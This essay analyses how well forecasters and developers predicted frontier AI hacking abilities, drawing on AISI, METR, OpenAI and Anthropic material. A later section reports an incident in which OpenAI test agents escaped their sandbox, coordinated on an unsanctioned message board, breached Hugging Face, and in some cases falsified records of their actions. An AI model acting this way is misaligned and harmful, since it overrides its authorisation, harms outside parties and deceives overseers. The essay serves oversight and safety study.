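- Some steps are much harder than others. In AISI's other simulation, "Cooling Tower", which involves industrial control systems, the first version of Mythos Preview got stuck on the ordinary office-network sections.

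AISI's averages allow a rough check. If every attempt ended at its first failed step, and each step succeeded with probability $p$, the average number of steps completed would be

$$\frac{p\,(1 - p^{32})}{1 - p}$$

Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps corresponds to a $p$ of about 95.3%, which implies finishing about 22% of its attempts, but it finished none. Mythos Preview's average of 22 steps corresponds to about 97.6%, which implies finishing 46%, but it finished 30%. Ten attempts are too few to rule out chance, but both models finished less often than they would if the steps were independent, which is what one would expect if a few hard steps stop most attempts. A model that always completed the first 17 steps, passed a single hard step 30% of the time, and then always completed the rest would average 21.5 steps and finish 30% of its attempts, which is very close to Mythos Preview's result.

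If the steps are equally hard, their average reliability is a useful early measure for forecasters. But if one step blocks most attempts, they need to know whether the next model will pass it, and average reliability could rise for months without indicating whether it will.

The results also don't show that Mythos Preview could break into a well-defended organisation, because it began with access to the network, faced no active defenders, and wasn't penalised for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concludes that it can attack at least small, weakly defended systems. Epoch AI reports a related argument from sceptics, who point out that GPT-5.5 came close to Mythos Preview on many benchmarks and that GPT-5.5's launch didn't cause a catastrophe. This is some evidence about the last step of the chain of inference, from capability to harm, though it covers only a short period.

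After AISI published an evaluation of Mythos Preview, a newer checkpoint with the same name became the first model to complete Cooling Tower, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI warns that a notable jump in capability doesn't always require a new model release. A regulation that requires tests only when a developer announces a new model could miss such a jump.

### A general index that stayed closer to its trend

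Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was a break at all, and pointed to a much wider measure. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks, most of which have nothing to do with hacking, into one number per model. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In a simple form,

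$$\text{score} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a(C - D)}}$$

where $C$ is the model's capability, $D$ is the benchmark's difficulty and $a$ sets how quickly scores rise. Suppose $a$ is 0.1. On a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, a model at 150 scores 50% and a model at 160 scores 73%. On an easier benchmark, with a difficulty of 120, the same two models score 95% and 98%. Easy benchmarks barely distinguish strong models, so the index becomes less certain as models outgrow them.

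The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cited a graph by the writer Ramez Naam to argue that Mythos was "not actually far off trend" on this index. He was responding to alarm about METR's chart, and objected that the chart's threshold was success only half the time and that it covered only software. He accepted that Mythos was very good at coding compared with earlier models, but said there was no evidence of an important step towards broad superintelligence.

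Marcus may well be right about general ability, but that isn't evidence against the jump in hacking. Suppose 5 of the 100 benchmarks in an index concern hacking, and a model is seven months ahead on those and exactly on trend on the rest. In a simple average, it would be about ten days ahead, too little to notice. The real index isn't a simple average, but it dilutes a narrow jump in much the same way. Marcus's objection to the 50% standard also doesn't apply to AISI's horizon, which requires 80%. He also warned that exponential trends seldom continue forever, as with a baby that doubles its weight in four months, but in this case the people who extended the trend underestimated how good models would become at hacking.

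Anthropic's own version of the index, which uses hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks, gave a different result. Anthropic's best models recently improved between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where Anthropic divided the earlier period from the recent one. The range is wide because few models set a new record and few of the benchmarks are hard enough for Mythos Preview. Anthropic warns that another reasonable choice of benchmarks could make the model look more or less exceptional, and it doesn't know whether the faster rate will continue.

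Both results can be correct, because Anthropic measured its progress against its own earlier models, and a developer can move well above its own trend while staying close to the industry's. Either way, a regulator tracking only general ability could not have known that the largest jump would be in exploit building.

### Whether Anthropic had trained for hacking

*Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's Cybersecurity Capabilities* (ypyl, 2026), a summary of Anthropic's announcement, reports that the model's hacking abilities came from general improvements in understanding code and reasoning, not from targeted training. This suggests that models can gain dangerous skills without being trained for them, so developers' training plans can't be relied on to give warning.

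Outsiders can't easily check this. Anthropic credits human researchers with the gains in general capability it could identify, but withholds the details because the research is sensitive. General and targeted training are also hard to separate, since much of what helps a programmer repair a flaw also helps an attacker exploit it.

Pulse 2.0's *OpenAI Reveals GPT-5.3-Codex, A Faster ‘Agentic’ Coding Model Built For Long-Running Work* reports that GPT-5.3-Codex, by contrast, was the first model OpenAI had trained directly to identify software vulnerabilities. SecurityBrief Asia also reports that OpenAI trained it for this. If developers had been required to disclose such training, a regulator might have had some notice of GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities, but would have had none of Mythos Preview's if Anthropic's account is right. Rapid progress in ordinary programming is probably a better warning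 sign, although it doesn't show when a model will become dangerous.

### OpenAI's warnings before "High" and "Critical"

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework defines two levels of hacking ability. A model is "High" if it removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, such as by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI reached the two levels about seven months apart.

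| Date | Public statement | Time before the designation |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | OpenAI expects models to reach High "in the near future" | Two to three months |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI plans as though each new model could reach High | 57 days |
| 23 January 2026 | Chief executive Sam Altman expects High "soon" | 13 days |
| **5 February 2026** | **OpenAI treats GPT-5.3-Codex as High** | |
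| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI can't rule out that Astra is Critical | 25 days |
| 18 August 2026 | OpenAI reports preliminary evidence that Astra may be Critical | 14 days |
| **1 September 2026** | **OpenAI designates Astra as Critical** | |

The November warning appeared in the system card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), published in December, explained the concern. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) adds that OpenAI linked the improvement particularly to models working on their own for longer. CISO Marketplace (2026) reported Altman's post in January.

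These warnings were correct, and they are the closest thing in this period to a successful public forecast of a dangerous capability. But OpenAI gave no date or probability with the warnings, so nobody can calculate their error. It also planned as though every new model could be High, so it did not have to predict which one would be.

OpenAI designated GPT-5.3-Codex as High as a precaution. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that there was no definitive evidence that the model was High, but it was the first to pass OpenAI's thresholds on all three of its hacking tests, so the company could not rule it out. Altman was less careful, calling it "our first model that hits 'high'" (Fortune, 2026).

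GPT-5.3-Codex was hardly better than its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, on two of these tests. OpenAI had judged that GPT-5.2-Codex was not High, and later explained that it lacked the consistency a real operation would need. The two models did equally well on the capture-the-flag challenges. On CVE-Bench, the test associated with consistency, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 87% and GPT-5.3-Codex 90%. OpenAI ran 34 challenges three times each, so the gap is about three attempts out of 102 and could easily be luck. The third test, which simulated network operations, may have mattered more. Even so, these results make it hard to defend a sharp boundary between the two models, and OpenAI was sensible to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without proof.

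On 7 August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical, based on tests over the previous few days and experts' assessments. It published the preliminary evidence on 18 August in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). OpenAI does not appear to have published a date or probability for reaching Critical before then. The warning therefore came from testing a model that already existed, and the model's weights could have been stolen before OpenAI announced stronger protection for them.

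OpenAI needed some of the further evidence because existing tests were no longer informative. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that Astra got a perfect score on ExploitBench, a public test of building exploits from known flaws. OpenAI worried that Astra might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed between June and August 2026. Astra did much better on it than GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous model, and used far fewer tokens. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-defended browser and operating system and turned them into working exploits. OpenAI concluded from these results that Astra was Critical. *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (Axios, 2026) notes that it was the first model OpenAI had placed at that level.

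In the 25 days between warning and designation, OpenAI paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules, monitored Astra's actions and delayed parts of its development. OpenAI attributes a two-week pause in some training to a separate incident involving Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), and at first gave only a small group of testers access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

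When tested with attempts to get around its safety training, Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden hacking requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance of getting past the model, an attacker who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one past it. Preventing misuse therefore depends heavily on the separate filters and account checks that OpenAI placed around Astra.

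## Who was surprised: outside forecasters and developers compared

A model like Mythos Preview can surprise the public for several reasons. Outsiders may have lacked data that the developer had, the developer may have had the data and still forecast wrongly, or nobody inside or outside the company may have been testing for the ability. These failures of disclosure, forecasting and testing call for different remedies. A law that makes developers publish more would give everyone better warning if the problem is disclosure, but it would help much less if developers can't forecast their own models' abilities.

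To tell a disclosure failure from a forecasting failure, one needs the developer's private forecast, dated before the result. Suppose outsiders forecast a score of $f_{\text{out}}$, the developer privately forecasts $f_{\text{in}}$, and the model scores $y$. The outsiders' error is then

$$y - f_{\text{out}} = (f_{\text{in}} - f_{\text{out}}) + (y - f_{\text{in}})$$

The first bracket is the gap between the two forecasts, and the second is the developer's error. If outsiders forecast 20%, the developer forecasts 45% and the model scores 50%, the outsiders' lack of private data probably explains about 25 points of their 30-point error. If the developer forecasts 22% instead, it probably explains only about 2 points. Developers may also be better or worse forecasters than outsiders, so a cleaner test would give one group the private data and a similar group only the public data.

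When nobody tested for an ability, there are no forecasts to compare. The best evidence would come from devising the missing test later and running it on the developer's older saved models. If those models already had the ability, people missed it because they hadn't tested for it.

### Steinhardt's contest

In August 2021, machine-learning professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group launched a contest to predict the best scores AI would reach on four benchmarks by 30 June in each of the next four years. Professional forecasters on the platform Hypermind competed for $5,000 per question. Steinhardt (2022) compared their first forecasts with the results in *AI forecasting one year in*.

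| Benchmark | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition problems) | 12.7% | 50.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 57.1% | 67.5% |
| Something Something v2 (video recognition) | 73.0% | 75.3% |
| Adversarial CIFAR-10 (images altered to fool the model) | 70.4% | 66.6% |

The best score on MATH was 6.9% when the contest opened. The forecasters expected it to rise by about 6 points, but it rose by 43. They had not expected a score above 50% until 2025, and Steinhardt had thought even that was too optimistic. The MATH and MMLU results both fell in the far tails of the forecasters' probability distributions.

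The MATH forecast looks somewhat worse than it was because the 50.3% result came out on the day the question closed. Hypermind's software also limited how much uncertainty forecasters could express. Eli Lifland, who took part, thought there was about a 40% chance that his MMLU interval would have been correct without this limit, but doubted that the limit explained his miss on MATH. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a forecasting group with a good record, about $2,500 for a MATH forecast with no such limit. Samotsvety gave roughly a one-in-four chance that the best score in 2026 would exceed 50.3%, a level that a model reached in 2022.

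A Google model achieved the MATH score. Google doesn't appear to have published what its researchers expected in August 2021, so nobody can tell how much of the 37.6-point error came from missing data and how much from poor forecasting. Steinhardt thinks the typical machine-learning researcher would have done worse than the forecasters. His group had created MATH, and at least one person had told them the benchmark was pointless because its problems were so far beyond what models could do. This is evidence about the field in general and doesn't show what Google's staff expected.

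Forecasters could probably have avoided some of the error by using public information. A reader of Steinhardt's post pointed out that researchers had tried very few models on MATH by 2021, and none with chain-of-thought reasoning, which was a good reason to forecast a wider range. On LAMBADA, an earlier benchmark, the best score had risen from 7.3% to 49% within a year of its introduction.

### Experts and superforecasters

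The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit, ran a larger tournament in 2022 with 80 experts and 89 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on earlier forecasting questions. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities both groups assigned to what later happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
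| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four misses are better treated as one mistake, since anyone who underestimated the general pace of AI would have made all of them. The experts did better on these questions, but the two groups were about equally accurate across all 38 settled questions, which also covered topics such as climate and weapons. Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend. The institute explains that many questions concerned unlikely events or slow-moving quantities, which suit such a program, so its accuracy doesn't show that it would have predicted the Olympiad result.

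Forecasters sometimes overestimate progress, as the same participants did with green technology. The superforecasters' median forecast for direct capture of carbon dioxide from air in 2024 was 0.32 million tonnes, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023) reports that an analysis of 64 AI questions on the forecasting site Metaculus in July 2021 found weak, inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected AI to progress faster than it did. The large underestimates of AI progress were on questions settled after that analysis.

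### An open trend and a panel that fell below it

Outsiders who want to forecast AI have one unusually good public resource, the time horizons that METR publishes for software tasks. As the newsletter Understanding AI explains, scores on different benchmarks are hard to compare, which makes it difficult to follow progress over many years. METR instead uses tasks that range from very easy to very hard and relates a model's success to the time $t$ that a skilled person needs. In simplified form,

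$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/H)^{\beta}}$$

where $H$ is the 50% time horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls off on longer tasks. The 80% horizon is shorter. If $H$ is 16 hours and $\beta$ is 0.85, the model succeeds 80% of the time only on tasks of up to about 3.1 hours.

In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR estimated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196 days over the whole series since 2019, every 131 days since 2023 and every 89 days since 2024. In March METR corrected its modelling, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. Anyone can extend these trends without access to a developer's data.

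Few forecasters seem to have relied on METR's doubling times. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its regular panel how long the best 80% horizon would be at the end of the year. It was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The table extends the same 1.5 hours using METR's doubling times, assuming that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon.

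| Doubling time | 80% horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|
| 196 days | 3.7 hours |
| 131 days | 5.8 hours |
| 89 days | 10.9 hours |

All three medians are below even the slowest of these. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes, so the best horizon had nearly reached the panel's year-end forecast with more than seven months to go. The forecasts were low partly because most of the panel had to answer without knowing the model's time horizon, although Anthropic had announced the model before the survey opened. But secrecy can't explain why the panel also discounted a public trend.

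The panel's longer forecast was similarly cautious. The median expert expected an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it by 2028. Starting from 1.5 hours and doubling every 196 days, the horizon would reach eight hours in August 2027. The panel may still be right to expect a slowdown, since trends do end, and better-informed people are also unsure. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE stands for software engineering) reports that one researcher raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. He calls his guesses unstable.

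METR's time-horizon chart is becoming less useful as a public warning. In May 2026 METR cautioned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its present tasks, and it put Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more. This will also be a loss for outside forecasters who use these measurements. For example, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026) explains that the AI Futures Project's model of when AI will replace human programmers uses time horizons to estimate how much effective compute AI would need to do so.

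### What developers expected

Developers have published much less about what they expected than outside forecasters have. OpenAI warned about hacking without giving dates or probabilities, and Anthropic doesn't appear to have published any of the internal estimates that its 2023 policy required before each training run.

One internal estimate did become public, though it concerns the speed of research rather than a particular ability. In its public report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that an unpublished version, which METR read, gave a less certain estimate. Its best guess was slightly under two, which Anthropic considered more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic allowed that the true factor could be above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators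 in the unpublished version. Anthropic knew more than it published, but mostly about how uncertain the estimate was.

Anthropic invited METR to study how much AI was speeding up the company's work. METR's staff spent 11 weeks there between August and October, where they had access to internal data and held about 15 interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true factor were nearer 1.3 or 3.

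The review suggests that, on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, adding unreleased models changed the estimated acceleration less than the choice of method did. Anthropic had published an acceleration of 1.7 times in the system card for Haiku 5.5. METR got 1.9 when it added models that Anthropic had not released, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4.

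That comparison covers only the evidence Anthropic allowed METR to publish, and Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence also had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations, who had complete access, were still very uncertain about how to combine it.

OpenAI's staff seem to have been surprised when one of their models began to solve many open problems in mathematics, even though they had been testing models on such problems for more than a year. Pachocki says in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that it was not clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss.

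### Models that only staff have seen

Outsiders are also judging older models than the ones developers have. METR's report lists three unreleased Anthropic models, which finished training in July, August to September, and September to October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Anthropic staff had already had the oldest model for at least three months when METR published on 5 November. A government deciding when to repair its hospitals' software could benefit more from learning about a model three months earlier than from a better forecasting formula.

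Axios reported on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, drew on more than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates. According to the article, many employees no longer believe these models can be released safely, and recent breakthroughs shocked the companies' own researchers. If the claims about the unreleased models and the researchers' surprise are right, the public lacked data, and the people who had it still didn't predict the results.

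Mills's report that researchers were "shocked" is weak evidence, though, because the sources are anonymous and a researcher can be shocked by an event they had given a 40% chance. Staff impressions have misled before. In informal Slack polls, Anthropic employees estimated that the company's newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, partly because people gave them with little thought. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report, citing its small sample and the framing of its questions.

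Staff can also use much more inference compute than most customers. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, describes a research run at Anthropic that produced 31 million tokens in about 36 hours. He estimates that a customer who used a $200-a-month plan to its limit would get about 3 million in the same time. The estimate depends on assumed prices, but it means that most customers could miss an ability that appears only with a lot of inference compute, even after the model is on sale.

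### When models disappointed

If developers could reliably foresee what their models would do, they would rarely spend heavily on disappointing ones. GPT-4.5 is the clearest example of such spending. Josh You of Epoch AI, who is outside OpenAI, told Transformer he believes that OpenAI thought the model worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller Anthropic model, and saw this as "a big disaster". Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.5 have similar values on OpenAI's published loss curve. GPT-4.5 therefore seems to have predicted text about as well as GPT-5.5, which was among the best hacking models AISI had tested by May 2026, but it still disappointed people.

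Transformer's second case is Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI. xAI pretrained it on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller rivals.

The public record probably contains too few cases of models that fell short of expectations, because a company can abandon such a model without announcing it. Models that exceed expectations usually become products or make headlines. Counting only the well-known surprises would therefore make AI seem to outpace forecasts more often than it does.

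### Is it mostly secrecy?

The basic argument for blaming secrecy comes from Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who also worked on the 2020 scaling laws. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he says that most research happens inside a few companies, so outsiders can't easily judge how fast it is going. For example, *Over eight months of progress in two* asks whether Mythos Preview was above trend because Anthropic had used an unusually large amount of training compute, in which case progress might soon slow again. The post guesses at about $10^{27}$ operations but found no reliable figures for recent models, so it couldn't settle the question. Anthropic could have settled it by publishing its training compute figure.

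Private data can also change informed people's minds. Mowshowitz says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors) that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration. He adds that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the rate of progress had otherwise stayed the same. He thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included.

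The argument against inside access as an aid to forecasting is that it helped people notice changes that had already happened. METR learned that Anthropic had sped up over the past year. It saw no major bottleneck for the next 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the review, and it isn't confident in its conclusion. OpenAI had all its own data when it trained GPT-4.5 and when its models began solving open problems.

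Secrecy probably explains most of the delay between a developer discovering an ability and the public learning of it. It probably explains much less of the failure to predict particular abilities before training, but the evidence for this is weaker because a company that had made an accurate forecast would often have had commercial reasons to keep it private. Testing failures are the hardest to count. Pachocki accepts that OpenAI may not be testing for the abilities its next models will have. If so, neither OpenAI's forecasters nor outside ones will have a specific question about those abilities to forecast.

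### Disclosures that would settle it

Developers' old forecasts would be the most useful thing to publish. According to Mowshowitz, the data METR saw included Anthropic's forecasts of a future model's metrics. For models already on sale, Anthropic could release its forecasts beside the scores, and rivals would learn little because they can test those models themselves. It would have to release all of them, since a company that could choose would release only the accurate ones. For future models, a developer could deposit its forecasts with an auditor before training and unseal them when the model is released. Making forecasts need not take much work. Steinhardt's group produced its own for MATH and MMLU in a one-hour meeting for *AI forecasting two years in* (2023).

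Dates would help almost as much. A developer could publish when a model finished training, when staff first tested it for an ability, when it first succeeded, and when the company first told outsiders. It could also list the dangerous abilities it tests for and the date it added each test. If a model passes a hacking test in the week staff introduce the test, the previous model may well have passed too. The developer can check by running the test on the older model.

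McCandlish defends the redactions by arguing that the details are commercially sensitive and could show others how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a serious objection to publishing methods, but it applies much less to publishing a predicted score, an actual score and two dates. If even those are sensitive, an evaluator with METR's level of access could run the comparison privately, giving the internal data to some forecasters and not to others, and publish only how much the data improved accuracy.

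According to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, Representative Greg Casar of Texas said after the Axios report that the public deserved to hear directly from the employees raising the alarm. Their testimony could establish what the unreleased models can do. To find out whether anyone predicted those capabilities, Congress would also need to ask for any forecasts the employees wrote beforehand.

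## The July 2026 Hugging Face breach: unexpected behaviour in testing

The forecasts discussed so far concern what models can do, but the surprise in July 2026 was how they behaved. While OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, hundreds of AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the site for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to attack a real company. OpenAI already knew that its models were good at hacking, but it could not predict from this when they would hack without permission.

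### From the first note to the shutdown

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks. In each task, an agent gets a program with a known flaw and has to build an exploit that retrieves a hidden piece of text. OpenAI wanted to measure the most its models could do, so it ran the test without the filters it uses for customers. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access.

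OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents from 7 July onwards. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them left more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

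The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's technical report of August 2026.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | In a training run, an agent leaves a note asking other agents for a missing file |
| 26 May | Agents have gained forbidden internet access; around this time an OpenAI team notices such access and the messages |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert; staff trace it to an ExploitGym run but decide not to stop the run |
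| 5 July | Agent activity has crashed an internal service; staff find that agents had compromised it and take it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests |
| 8 July | Agents set up a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face, which detects the intrusion and cuts off their access |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to begin stopping the ExploitGym runs |
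| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shuts down the research model and its relatives, and stops training them |

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Three days later, OpenAI discovered that its own agents were responsible. An alert about a separate attack by agents on OpenAI's own systems led to this discovery. The alert came eight days after the break-in at Hugging Face began.

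OpenAI had also paused some tests between 5 and 7 July. During that pause, staff closed the route the agents had used but didn't address the agents' tendency to look for one. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the leaders handling the July incident did not know about the message board or understand why the communication mattered, although another team had seen it in May. In response to the breach, OpenAI delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs and paused some training for two weeks. Each of these pauses followed an alert or a discovery rather than a forecast.

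METR's figures have some limits. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company set the period they could examine and could redact their report. They had about 1,300 very long transcripts, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack, for much of the analysis. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. METR found only small, obvious tests of such falsification but couldn't rule out subtler ones. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see.

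### Which parts had precedents

The hacking ability itself was largely expected. OpenAI had treated its best models as "High" in hacking since February, and the UK's AI Security Institute had been measuring rapid progress. In its first statement about the breach, OpenAI (2026) cited the institute's finding that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol were increasingly able to sustain long, complex operations. OpenAI said the breach implied that these abilities carry over to real systems.

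The official ratings were less up to date. OpenAI's first statement gave no rating for the research model. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that AI safety experts took the breach as a sign that OpenAI's models had reached the "Critical" level. On 7 August, almost four weeks after the attack began, OpenAI said for the first time that it couldn't rule out that level for Astra. The breach alone doesn't settle whether the models had reached Critical, because OpenAI's definition refers to many well-defended critical systems, and Hugging Face is one company.

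The agents' abilities were surprising partly because there were so many of them. METR believes the group reached milestones that even a very long-running single agent probably could not have reached. It adds that it is hard to know how difficult these milestones were. Some agents risked failing their own task to run experiments that would give the others information. The hacking tests described earlier score each attempt separately, so they would not have measured what a large group could do together.

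The behaviour also had precedents. For about a decade, OpenAI has studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In May, agents in other training runs had used login credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. Willison (2026) also refers to an undisclosed attack in May by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software written in the Ruby programming language.

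OpenAI attributes the breach to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events": impossible tasks, models that persisted for a long time, and messages that drew agents away from their original goals. The first was already known, since ExploitGym's creators had estimated that 30–40% of the target programs could not be exploited through the intended flaw. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks (22%), and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed there as a solved one. A safety test with only solvable tasks would probably have found far less of this behaviour.

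According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators of such incidents to ask whether the behaviour emerged suddenly. That question was outside the scope of METR's own investigation, but OpenAI's later review partly answers it. The more serious kinds of unauthorised communication, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply over one of the training runs that produced the research model. OpenAI found this only by searching old records after the breach. If anyone had been measuring the trend in June, a forecaster could perhaps have extended it.

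No published forecast appears to have covered coordinated action by many agents. OpenAI describes the breach as the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation. Its capability levels describe what a model can do, but not how likely thousands of copies are to cooperate without being asked. People had imagined something similar. Platformer quotes Zvi Mowshowitz as saying that readers of an online forum would have "dismissed" the story "as too on the nose" if someone had posted it as fiction. But an imagined scenario without a probability or a date does little to help a developer decide when to stop a test.

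### A motive that was hard to guess

The first explanation of the agents' motive for the breach was incomplete. In July, OpenAI and Fortune (2026) both said the agents had been looking for answers to the test in Hugging Face's datasets. METR found that within hours of setting up the main message board, agents had worked out how to produce the answer to any task. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked.

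Agents had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check their records and reject any answer not obtained in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had. The attack could not have improved their scores. Even a forecaster who knew exactly how good the models were at hacking would have had to predict this mistaken inference and how hundreds of agents would act on it.

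Behaviour also depends much more on the setting than ability does. In preliminary experiments after the breach, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and surrounding software that customers use. A rate measured in one setting can therefore be wrong by a factor of 100 in another.

### Why tests miss rare behaviour

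Suppose a model does something harmful with probability $p$ each time someone uses it, and the uses are independent. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once in $n$ trials is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

and the expected number of occurrences is $np$. The table shows the results for a behaviour with a rate of one in a million.

| Trials or uses | Chance of at least one occurrence | Expected occurrences |
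|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.01% | 0.0001 |
| 10,000 | 1% | 0.01 |
| 1 million | 63% | 1 |
| 1 billion | Almost 100% | 1,000 |

If a behaviour occurs about once in a million uses, a developer that ran 10,000 trials would have a 99% chance of never seeing it, but it would occur about 1,000 times in a billion uses. The developer would need about 3 million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing it even once. Seeing nothing in 10,000 trials is also consistent with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000, which would mean 300,000 occurrences in a billion uses.

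The breach doesn't fit this calculation well, because the agents were not independent. After one agent left a message, others found it and changed what they were doing. METR looked at 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, and over 90% of them joined in.

In an invented example, one agent in 10,000 starts a message board, and hundreds of others join if they can find it. A trial with 100 agents has about a 1% chance of producing a board, while a run with 20,000 agents has an 86% chance. If a board appears in the larger run, hundreds of agents misbehave together instead of one or two. Testing one agent at a time would never show the others joining.

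### Forecasting rare behaviour from small samples

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, try to predict rare failures without running millions of trials. An ordinary test records whether a query produced a harmful answer. The researchers estimate the probability that it would, which they call the query's elicitation probability. If a model refuses a request 999 times in 1,000 and gives a harmful answer once, an ordinary test will probably record a refusal, while this method records a risk of 0.1%.

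The next step is to see how the risk of the worst query grows as the number of queries increases. If $p_n$ is the elicitation probability that only one query in $n$ reaches, their formula amounts to

$$-\ln p_n = k\,n^{-r}$$

where $k$ and $r$ are positive constants. This is a power law in the negative logarithm of a probability, much like the scaling laws for training loss. They fit it to the ten highest elicitation probabilities in the test and then extend it to larger numbers of queries.

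In the invented example below, the developer has measured the first two rows, and each tenfold increase in queries multiplies $-\ln p_n$ by 0.75.

| Queries, $n$ | $-\ln p_n$ | Probability of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 6.91 | 0.1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 5.18 | 0.6% |
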